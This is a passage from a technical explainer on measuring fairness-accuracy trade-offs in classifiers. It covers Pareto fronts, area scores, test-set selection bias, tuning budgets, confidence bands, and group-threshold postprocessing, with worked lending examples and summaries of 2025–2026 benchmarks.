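| 2 | 0.785 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.030 |

The model with $\lambda = 1$ is less accurate than the one with $\lambda = 0.5$ and also has a larger gap, so nobody would choose it. This can happen by chance or because the gap differs from its smooth substitute. Removing every model that another one beats on both accuracy and gap leaves the Pareto front, which here is the other four models.

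Papers use different axes for accuracy-fairness plots. Gupta and colleagues put accuracy on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical one, so the best results are at the lower right. Other papers plot 100 minus the gap, so that higher is better. Each point in Gupta and colleagues' plots pairs a mean accuracy with a maximum gap, not the results of one model.

### The accuracy limit under parity

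With base rates of 0.50 and 0.25, even a perfect model would have to give up accuracy to reach parity. A classifier that gets all 1,000 applicants right accepts 300 of 600 in group A and 100 of 400 in group B. To equalize the selection rates at some value $s$ between 0.25 and 0.50, it must wrongly reject $600(0.50 - s)$ people in group A and wrongly accept $400(s - 0.25)$ in group B. The total number of mistakes is smallest at $s = 0.50$, where the classifier makes 100, all in group B. No classifier with a parity distance of zero can therefore exceed 90% accuracy.

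If we allow a distance of $\Delta$, the classifier can stop earlier, and the limit becomes

$$\text{accuracy} \leq 0.90 + 0.4\,\Delta \quad \text{for } \Delta \leq 0.25.$$

This is a straight line from 90% accuracy at a distance of zero to 100% at 0.25. Real curves bend more because many people's qualifications are hard to predict. Accepting someone with a 48% chance of being qualified, instead of rejecting them, lowers the chance of a correct decision only from 52% to 48%. Once all such borderline people have been accepted, getting closer to parity requires accepting people with a 20% chance, which lowers the chance of a correct decision from 80% to 20% for each of them, so the last steps toward parity reduce accuracy the most.

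Equalized odds has no such limit, because a perfect classifier satisfies it. An imperfect classifier may still have to give up accuracy to reduce its equalized odds distance. In the earlier example, rejecting a random quarter of the people accepted from group A reduced that distance but lowered accuracy from 0.81 to 0.765. Better predictions could have avoided that loss, but they cannot raise the 90% limit under demographic parity.

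The limit also doesn't mean that a particular model must lose accuracy. A model with 81% accuracy is well below the line, and a better one could be both more accurate and fairer.

All these accuracies measure agreement with the recorded labels. In the earlier example of biased records, the classifier that copied the records has a measured accuracy of 100%. The one that got everyone right has half the parity distance but a measured accuracy of only 95%, because the records are wrong about 50 people. On the plot, halving the parity distance appears to lower accuracy by five points, but true accuracy has risen from 95% to 100%.

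### One score for a whole curve

Comparing curves by eye is hard, so some papers reduce each one to an area, also known as a hypervolume. Gupta and colleagues calculate theirs as follows:

1. Subtract from each accuracy the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.
2. Discard models whose gap is larger than the gap in the true labels.
3. Keep the Pareto front of the remaining models.
4. Draw a bar from each model's gap to the next larger one, as high as the accuracy of the model with the smaller gap. A user who can tolerate a gap of 0.08 can't use a model with a gap of 0.10.
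5. Divide the total area of the bars by the area under the limit for a perfect classifier, so that the best possible score is 1.

On Adult, their own method scored 0.307 and the next best, MIFR, scored 0.251. That difference in scores corresponds to roughly 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the range of gaps, using the base rates given earlier (31.0% for men and 11.3% for women). Readers can't tell from the score alone where on the curve the advantage lies.

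That matters when curves cross. Take two methods for the loan data:

| Gap | Accuracy, method 1 | Accuracy, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Rejecting every applicant is 60% accurate here, and the true labels have a gap of 0.25. If the last bar extends to 0.25, the area score is 0.46 for method 1 and 0.42 for method 2. But a lender that can tolerate a gap of 0.10 or more should choose method 2. Method 1 scores higher because it is much more accurate at small gaps, which this lender doesn't need.

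The ranking also depends on the reference point, the combination of low accuracy and large gap from which the area is measured. If the area extends to a gap of 0.50 instead of 0.25, method 2 has the larger area, 0.49 to 0.47. The accuracy baseline also matters when one method reaches smaller gaps than the other. A lower baseline makes the bars taller, so the extra range that method covers adds more to its area.

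Another summary is the distance from an ideal model. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, use

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{accuracy})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}^2},$$

where lower is better. The best model from method 1 gets 0.170 and the best from method 2 gets 0.164, so this score prefers method 2 while the original area score prefers method 1. It treats a point of accuracy and a point of gap as interchangeable, which few lenders or regulators have decided they are. For parity, its ideal is also impossible to reach when base rates differ.

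If a tolerance is known, it is better to report the accuracy at that tolerance. If not, the whole curve is more informative than any of these scores.

A method's score also depends on the downstream classifier. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison on Adult, MIFR came second when the classifier was a small neural network. LAFTR, the adversarial method from 2018, came second with logistic regression, scoring 0.235, but fifth of six with random forests, scoring 0.089. Gupta and colleagues' method came first with every classifier, so their main result doesn't depend on which one is used.

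### Fronts picked on test data

Keeping only the models on the Pareto front means choosing them by their results. If those results come from the test data, the front will include models that scored well by chance.

Suppose a researcher trains 50 models that are all truly 81% accurate and tests each on 10,000 people. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{10{,}000}} = 0.0039.$$

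The largest of 50 independent normal values is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model appears to be about 0.9 percentage points better than it is. The effect is smaller when the models share a test set, because many of them tend to misclassify the same people. The next table compares independent errors with a shared test set on which any two models classify 10% of people differently.

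| Models tried | Excess with independent errors | Excess with 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 50 | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 90 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |

Noise can create the appearance of a trade-off. If the measurement errors in accuracy and in the gap are unrelated, an average of 4.5 out of 50 equally good models will land on the front. These models always form a rising curve, because any model on the front with higher accuracy than another also has a larger gap. A reader would see several choices between fairness and accuracy, even though all 50 models perform equally well.

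Gupta and colleagues used the test data only to evaluate representations, but they computed the fronts from those evaluations, so some of this error remains. It probably doesn't explain their method's lead over MIFR, because both methods had about 30 models and would have benefited from it about equally.

The remedy is to find the front on the validation data, then measure the chosen models on the test data and plot all of them. Some will not be on the test front, but they should stay in the plot because removing them would be another selection on test data. Similarly, if a lender picks the most accurate model with a validation gap of at most 0.05 and that model's test gap is 0.06, the paper should report 0.06.

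*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026) compares 13 methods on seven image datasets and shows how much results can change between validation and test data. Tan, Hu and Zhang sorted each method's chosen model into one of four categories, according to whether it raised or lowered accuracy in each group compared with an ordinary model. One method, which retrains only the last layer of a network, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets in the validation data, but on only two in the test data. For 12 of the 13 methods, the category was the same in validation and test data on only two to five datasets.

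### Unequal budgets and unequal coverage

Training more models with a method gives it more chances to look good. In the table above, a method with 90 models gains up to 0.4 points over one with 10 through luck alone. A wider search may also find settings that are actually better, but then the comparison partly reflects tuning effort. Researchers know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it, so the usual danger is that they leave competing methods at default settings.

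The number of points affects an area score even when there is no noise. Without the model that has a gap of 0.10, method 2's score would fall from 0.42 to 0.32, because the low bar that starts at 0.02 would extend to 0.18. Gupta and colleagues trained 10 models each for LAFTR and another adversarial method, and 90 for a third. The method with 90 models still had the lowest score on Adult, 0.087.

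The range of settings can matter more than the number. A weight of 1 in one method isn't comparable to a weight of 1 in another, so giving both the same list of values doesn't make the comparison fair. For the method with 90 models, the original paper gave no range, so Gupta and colleagues had to choose one. A low score may then mean that the method can't produce small gaps with good accuracy, or that nobody tried the settings that would. If one method's models have gaps from 0.01 to 0.05 and another's from 0.08 to 0.20, the plot doesn't show which is more accurate at any given gap.

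Researchers can reduce these problems by giving each method the same number of trials, extending the settings until the curve covers the gaps of interest, and listing every setting tried. Even with the same number of trials, methods aren't comparable if they start from different base models or enforce different tolerances.

### Two benchmarks that tested tuning

Tan and colleagues ran 100 to 200 trials of each method on each dataset, varying the learning rate, the optimizer (the rule that updates a network's weights) and the method's own settings. They tuned the ordinary model in the same way and kept the version whose accuracy in each of the two groups came closest overall to the best observed for that group. The benchmark took more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, which helps explain why few papers tune this thoroughly.

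Most of the fairness methods didn't reliably outperform the tuned ordinary model. The most consistent improvement came from RandAugment, which randomly alters training images, for example by rotating them, and doesn't use the sensitive attribute. It raised overall performance on all seven datasets. The parity distance fell on five datasets, on four of them by about half a point or less, and the difference in accuracy between groups widened on five. These results are weaker than the consistent gains in parity that Tan and colleagues credit to RandAugment.

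Despite this result, fairness methods can reduce the parity distance. Tan and colleagues chose models by each group's accuracy, but a lender with a limit on the parity distance would choose differently. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, the ordinary model had a parity distance of 0.328 between men and women. A method that penalizes the gap during training lowered it to 0.241 and lost just under one percentage point of accuracy. Another lowered it to 0.069 but lost 6.3 percentage points. Both are reasonable points on a curve, but a benchmark that reports one model per method can't show what lies between them.

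Tan and colleagues also varied how they trained the ordinary model, comparing four optimizers, six batch sizes and four network sizes on five measures for each dataset. The optimizer caused the most variation in 23 of the 35 comparisons. On Facet, where the model predicts whether a face is visible, the accuracy gap between men and women was 4.2 points with one optimizer and 6.8 with another. Across the 13 fairness methods, the gap ranged from 2.8 to 6.3 points. Researchers who use one optimizer for every method could therefore mistake a poor match between method and optimizer for a difference in fairness.

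The benchmark also covers large vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. The researchers only prompted these models, so each has a single point instead of a curve. Larger models weren't reliably fairer. The accuracy gap, averaged over the datasets, grew from 3.9 points in the smallest version of LLaVA-1.6 to 7.3 in the largest, but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemma 3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

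In July 2026, Angelozzi and Arcolezi reported that tuning made little difference on tabular data. Their main subject is privacy, and they tested whether fairness methods still worked for classifiers trained on artificial records, generated with enough noise to protect the real people in the data. ("DP" in their paper means differential privacy, not demographic parity.) Methods that adjust a trained model's predictions gave the best trade-offs, while two methods that act during training made only moderate improvements.

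To check whether poor settings were to blame, they tried 25 combinations of settings for each of these two methods. They varied the maximum number of training rounds and the stopping rule for one method, and the size and range of the grid of possible penalties that the other searches. They plotted the results for COMPAS with one type of classifier, found only modest differences, and kept their conclusion.

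The two benchmarks' results are compatible because the researchers tuned different things. Angelozzi and Arcolezi kept the tolerance fixed, the setting that moves a model along the curve, and left the underlying classifier at its defaults. Tan and colleagues changed how the classifier learned. The July result is evidence that search settings didn't limit those two methods on COMPAS, but not that tuning is unimportant for tabular data in general. Angelozzi and Arcolezi acknowledge that extensively tuned models might behave differently.

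### Confidence bands for the best achievable curve

A curve drawn as a single line doesn't show its sampling error. Taufiq and colleagues tested one model on two samples of COMPAS defendants. One of the curves looks worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%, so a reader might conclude that it came from a worse method.

Their solution is a band around the best achievable curve. For each level of accuracy, the curve gives the smallest gap that any model of a given type, such as a neural network, can have while being at least that accurate on the whole population. If a method's results lie above the band, its gap is larger than necessary, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess.

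The first step is to estimate the curve with less computation. A single network that takes $\lambda$ as an extra input replaces the separate networks otherwise trained for each value of $\lambda$. During training, $\lambda$ changes at random, so the network learns to behave like a model trained with whatever value it is given. The user then varies $\lambda$ to trace the curve. In the reported experiments, this approach took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate models.

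The second step uses calibration data, which played no part in training, to find the upper edge of the band:

1. Choose a value of $\lambda$ and measure the network's accuracy and gap on the calibration data.
2. Calculate a lower limit for the accuracy and an upper limit for the gap, each with 97.5% confidence.
3. With at least 95% confidence, both limits hold, so a model at least that accurate with a gap at most that large exists.

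Suppose the calibration data contain 1,200 people from group A and 800 from group B, the network is 81% accurate, and it accepts 45% of group A and 35% of group B. The normal approximation gives a lower limit of 0.793 for accuracy and an upper limit of 0.143 for the gap. The smallest achievable gap at 79.3% accuracy is therefore at most 0.143. Poor training would make this limit less useful but still valid, because the network itself is an example of a classifier within both limits.

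The lower edge is harder to estimate because a better model than this network might exist. The same calculation in the other direction gives an accuracy of at most 0.827 and a gap of at least 0.057. The true lower limit is 0.057 minus the network's shortfall, the unknown amount by which its gap exceeds the smallest achievable gap at its accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues estimate the shortfall by training a few ordinary models, usually two, at random values of $\lambda$. If any of them has a smaller gap than the network's curve at the same accuracy, they lower the edge by the largest difference. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall becomes negligible with enough training data.

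The bands were tested on two tabular datasets, one image dataset and one text dataset. The extra models moved the lower edge for only two of 12 curves. Across all the experiments, the share of results above the band was 45% for an adversarial method, 35% for a method that adjusts predictions after training, and 3% for the best rival method. No method had more than 3% of its results below the band.

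The upper edge is more trustworthy than the lower edge. Few results fell below the lower edge, which is encouraging but shows only that these particular methods rarely beat it. The 95% confidence also applies to one value of $\lambda$ at a time, so the chance that the whole band is right is lower. The method also needs calibration data that could otherwise be used for training, which is a real drawback for a dataset as small as COMPAS.

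A band of this kind differs from the theoretical limit for a perfect classifier, which ignores what a particular type of model can learn. On the Adult dataset, none of the methods that Taufiq and colleagues tried reached such a limit, taken from earlier work. Falling short of it is therefore weak evidence against a method.

Neither 2026 benchmark draws uncertainty bands around an achievable curve. Tan and colleagues list standard deviations in an appendix and use significance tests to compare the methods' average ranks. Angelozzi and Arcolezi calculated 95% intervals from 20 seeds but left them out of the main plots because some methods' intervals were so wide that they dominated the figures. Readers most need to see the intervals for those methods, and a separate panel for each method would have made room for them.

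## Comparing methods with different base models and tolerances

Cruz and Hardt argued that differences in base models and tolerances had distorted seven years of comparisons with postprocessing, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Postprocessing leaves a trained model's scores unchanged and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group.

The base model matters because a fairness method built on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, may beat a postprocessed logistic regression only because gradient boosting predicts better. The tolerance matters because most fairness methods leave some gap, while researchers usually postprocess to a gap of exactly zero, which lowers accuracy more. They do so partly because exact equality has a simple algorithm, while the popular packages had no efficient version that allowed a tolerance until Cruz and Hardt wrote one.

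Newer papers still compare methods this way. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses the same type of base model, a neural network, for postprocessing and for its unconstrained baseline, but it postprocesses to exact equalized odds. In a loan example in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025), the exact solution is one end of a postprocessing curve and has an accuracy of about 0.795, compared with 0.833 for the unconstrained classifier. A paper that plots only the exact solution omits the rest of that curve.

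### Postprocessing to a chosen tolerance

Suppose the original classifier for the 1,000 applicants gets its decisions from these scores, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Group and score | Qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.94 | 180 | 12 |
| A, 0.56 | 60 | 48 |
| A, 0.20 | 60 | 240 |
| B, 0.67 | 60 | 30 |
| B, 0.13 | 40 | 270 |

Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates. A threshold of 0.9 gives group A a false positive rate of 0.04 and a true positive rate of 0.60, and a threshold of 0.5 gives it 0.20 and 0.80. Choosing between thresholds at random gives the pairs in between. Let $H_g$ be the set of all pairs $(f_g, t_g)$ of false and true positive rates that group $g$ can have in this way. If the group has $n_{g1}$ qualified and $n_{g0}$ unqualified members, postprocessing to a tolerance $r$ means solving

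$$\min \sum_g \left[n_{g1}(1 - t_g) + n_{g0} f_g\right] \quad \text{with } (f_g, t_g) \in H_g,\ |t_A - t_B| \leq r,\ |f_A - f_B| \leq r.$$

The sum is the expected number of mistakes, and the last two conditions keep the equalized odds distance at or below $r$. This is a linear program, which standard software solves in seconds.

With $r = 0$, both groups must have the same pair of rates. The best pair is a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.60, which group B already has. Group A could have the same true positive rate with a false positive rate of only 0.04, so exact equality requires making its decisions worse. One way is to randomly reject about 4% of the applicants with a score of 0.94 and accept about 6% of everyone else in the group. The classifier then makes 220 mistakes in total, for an accuracy of 0.78.

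With $r = 0.05$, group A can have a true positive rate of 0.65. The classifier accepts everyone with a score of 0.94 and a random quarter of those with 0.56, which gives 199 mistakes and an accuracy of 0.801. Allowing a gap of 0.05 therefore recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost under exact equality.

### Unprocessing

Suppose a paper introduces a fairness method with an accuracy of 0.819 and an equalized odds distance of 0.05. It compares the method with the exact postprocessing above and claims an accuracy lead of 3.9 percentage points. The lead shrinks to 1.8 points when the postprocessing is also allowed a distance of 0.05.

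We can use what Cruz and Hardt call unprocessing to find out where the remaining 1.8 points come from. It keeps the fairness method's scores but sets each group's threshold to maximize accuracy, with no limit on the gap. Suppose the method accepts 195 qualified and 18 unqualified people from group A, and 60 qualified and 18 unqualified people from group B. Another 45 qualified and 30 unqualified people in group A score just below the threshold. Accepting them reduces the number of mistakes by 15, and no other change of threshold helps.

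| Classifier | Mistakes | Accuracy | Equalized odds distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 190 | 0.810 | 0.20 |
| Original model, postprocessed to 0 | 220 | 0.780 | 0 |
| Original model, postprocessed to 0.05 | 199 | 0.801 | 0.05 |
| Fairness method | 181 | 0.819 | 0.05 |
| Fairness method, unprocessed | 166 | 0.834 | 0.20 |

Without any constraint, the fairness method's scores are 2.4 points more accurate than the original model's, so the comparison is between a better model and a worse one. If an ordinary gradient boosting model ranks the applicants just as well, postprocessing it to a tolerance of 0.05 also gives an accuracy of 0.819, and the fairness method is no more accurate.

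If no ordinary model can match the fairness method's scores, the method's useful contribution is better prediction. Anyone can then apply group thresholds to those scores and choose a different tolerance without retraining the model.

Unprocessing usually changes an ordinary model very little. If a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of being qualified in every group, the most accurate threshold is 0.5 for every group, which the original model here already uses.

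### The experiment with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested four ordinary learners (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) and five fairness methods. Two methods transform the data before training, and three constrain the training itself. Not every method works with every learner, so there were 20 combinations, including the four learners used without a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt trained each combination with 50 randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per scenario.

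There were 11 scenarios on six datasets: the five ACS tasks with four racial groups, the same tasks with only White and Black people, and the medical dataset MEPS with three groups. In each scenario, the researchers

1. unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data,
2. picked the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness,
3. postprocessed it on the validation data to tolerances from zero up to its own gap, in steps of 0.01, and
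4. compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

In every scenario, this model's curve matched or beat those of all the other models at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison slightly favored the other models, because the best of 1,000 test results are partly due to luck. Exponentiated gradient, one of the strongest alternatives, took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting.

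The 11 scenarios differ in difficulty, and ten of them reuse the same five tasks. With only two groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 on four of the five tasks, and below 0.01 on two of them, so any method had little unfairness to remove. On MEPS the confidence intervals were wide, so a small advantage for another method could have gone undetected.

Cruz and Hardt advise taking the best available unconstrained model and setting group thresholds. But on three of the five ACS tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, which they then unprocessed. They suggest that the extra computation these methods use may have improved the scores. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that setting group thresholds on one good set of scores is enough, but weaker evidence that fairness methods never help produce those scores.

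### The argument for postprocessing

The argument has four premises:

1. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, postprocessing them is close to the best that any classifier can do under equalized odds.
2. Ordinary training produces such scores.
3. The decision-maker knows each person's group and may use it.
4. There are enough data to set thresholds that still work on new people.

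If all four hold, a more complicated method can't do much better.

Hardt and colleagues proved the first premise, and similar results hold for other criteria. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the most accurate rule under demographic parity, or when only one of the two error rates must be equal across groups, always uses a threshold for each group. Equalized odds may also require random decisions.

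The second premise is easier to dispute. Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that correcting a model after training "can be highly suboptimal", and concluded that the learning process itself must take the constraint into account. Nathan Srebro co-wrote both this paper and the one that proposed postprocessing.

Postprocessing can fail when the model that is more accurate before correction is less accurate under equalized odds. Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200, half of each group is qualified, and a model may use only one of two tests. The first test is right for 90% of group A and 50% of group B, while the second is right for 75% of each group. Within each group, both tests' errors fall equally on qualified and unqualified people. Training for accuracy selects the first test, which is right for 82% of people overall. But its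 results in group B are no better than chance, so exact equalized odds requires chance-level accuracy in group A too, and postprocessing reduces overall accuracy to 50%. The second test satisfies equalized odds without correction, so its accuracy stays at 75%.

The failure occurs because the model can use only one test. A model that could use both would keep the information that group B needs. Cruz and Hardt accept that such counterexamples exist, but found none among their 11,000 models. They suggest that gradient boosting gets close to the true probabilities on tabular data. This is plausible for datasets with hundreds of thousands of people, but they inferred it from their results and could not check it directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities in the ACS data. They also say scores may be further from optimal on a dataset as small as MEPS.

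Woodworth and colleagues argue that finding the best model under exact equalized odds is computationally intractable, and they propose a weaker condition that is easier to satisfy.

*FedFACT* (2025), a paper on training a shared model across several data holders, objects that postprocessing is "unable to debias learned representations". This matters to a data owner who releases a representation, because adjusting the thresholds of one classifier doesn't limit how unfair other people's classifiers can be. A bank that only needs fair decisions from its own model can ignore the objection.

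### Images

Cruz and Hardt left images and text for later work. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tested postprocessing on two datasets of face photographs as well as Adult and COMPAS. They limited the demographic parity distance instead of the equalized odds distance. On each dataset, all the methods started from the same pretrained network, which reduces the problem of comparing methods with different base models.

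The paper's own method, GFB, also uses group thresholds, but it changes the training first. It pushes scores between the ordinary threshold and the fairest one toward the fairest one, while still rewarding accurate predictions. This is meant to let a small increase in the tolerance improve more decisions. The table gives area scores averaged over five runs, where higher is better. FairBayes uses only postprocessing. EPO and FairBiNN build fairness into training and need a new model for every point on the curve.

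| Dataset | FairBayes | GFB | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (images) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace (images) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

Plain postprocessing scored below GFB on all four datasets and below at least one of the other two methods on three. The evidence is strongest for CelebA, where GFB's lead over FairBayes was between 0.087 and 0.098 in the middle half of the runs. On COMPAS, the median lead was only 0.002. FairBayes also did better than EPO and FairBiNN on every dataset when measured by a second score that penalizes poor points on the curve.

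These results cast doubt on whether adding thresholds to an ordinary image model is always enough. This fits the theory, since the scores of a network trained on photographs may be far from the true probabilities. But Sakata and Fukuchi didn't unprocess the competing models, so we can't tell how much of each lead comes from better scores. GFB also uses group thresholds, so its success isn't evidence against them. It suggests that training can prepare a model for postprocessing.

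### Decisions without group membership

Group thresholds require recording each applicant's group and applying different standards based on it, which the law may forbid. Since 1991, Title VII has barred US employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment-related tests.

One reply is to postprocess with an estimate of the group. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, give a method that works for both demographic parity and equalized odds, whether or not the group is known at decision time. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that an applicant is qualified, and let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the estimated probabilities that the applicant belongs to each group. If group A makes up 60% of applicants, the best rule under demographic parity accepts people with

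$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{q_A}{0.6} - \frac{q_B}{0.4}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. With $\lambda = 0.12$, someone with an 80% chance of belonging to group A needs a $p$ above 0.55, and someone with a 30% chance needs only 0.425. If the groups are known, the rule reduces to two thresholds, 0.60 for group A and 0.35 for group B.

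Chzhen and colleagues prove limits on the error and the gap that depend on how good the estimates are. If the features reveal little about group membership, the rule can hardly treat the groups differently, and closing a gap may reduce accuracy much more than it would if the groups were known. A rule that doesn't use recorded group membership may still fail to satisfy the law, since it sets a higher threshold for people whose features suggest they belong to group A.

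*CAFP* (2026) takes the simpler approach of averaging two predictions from the model, one for each value of the sensitive attribute. If an applicant would score 0.7 as a man and 0.5 as a woman, the result is 0.6 either way. This removes the direct effect of the attribute but not the effect of features that stand in for it, so a gap between groups can remain.

Kenfack and colleagues build fairness into the training of a tabular foundation model and hide each new person's group at prediction time. One of their comparisons deals with the base-model problem well because it includes a version trained without the fairness components but with the same architecture, kind of data and amount of training. The fair versions had smaller gaps than this one from early in training onward.

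They also compared their models with exponentiated gradient on income data from Alabama, at tolerances from 0.01 to 1. Their models matched or beat it on both error-rate measures when the sensitive attribute was gender, but did worse on both when it was age. The main experiments don't include group-specific thresholds on the most accurate foundation model, a comparison that is needed given Cruz and Hardt's result. Setting those thresholds would require group membership, which isn't available in this setting, so a fair test would use estimated groups.

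### Does the improvement carry over to other datasets?

Even if postprocessing is the best use of a set of scores, thresholds chosen on one sample may fail on another. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's version of postprocessing, in eight evaluations covering lending, criminal justice, health care and other areas. With a demographic parity constraint, the gap fell in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, and rose in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05.

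The five failures among the large gaps come from how Narla chose the thresholds and measured the gaps. Four occurred on COMPAS and ACS data, where very small groups determined the maximum gap. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap fell in all four cases. The fifth occurred with a random forest that predicted student performance. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training data, which the forest had fitted perfectly, and the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. With thresholds chosen on held-out data, the gap fell to 0.007.

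The three increases among the small gaps are a tolerance problem. The largest was from 0.009 to 0.031, which is still small. A method with a tolerance of 0.05 would have left these models unchanged, as FairBayes does whenever the gap is within its tolerance.

Narla's accuracy losses are harder to interpret because Narla chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) instead of ordinary accuracy. In one lending model, the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. Narla acknowledges that the change of objective and the fairness constraint both contribute to such effects, and that separating them would require thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy without the constraint. Unprocessing with the same objective would provide that baseline.

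Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used a harsher test in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. They modeled the causal relationships in five datasets, generated similar artificial datasets from slightly different versions of those models, and searched for pairs of artificial datasets on which a fairness method had opposite effects. ThresholdOptimizer was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and learner, and Calibrated Equalized Odds, another postprocessing method, was robust in 2. For logistic regression on Adult, ThresholdOptimizer raised the true positive gap by 0.27 on one artificial dataset and lowered it by 0.10 on another.

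Because the search looked for failures, 5 in 15 is not the success rate to expect on real data. Monjezi and colleagues didn't run the same search on methods that constrain training, so the result doesn't show that those methods are more reliable. It does suggest that thresholds that worked on one population may not work on another. A lender that moves into a new state should measure the gap there and, if necessary, reset the thresholds, which takes seconds once it has enough labeled cases from each group.
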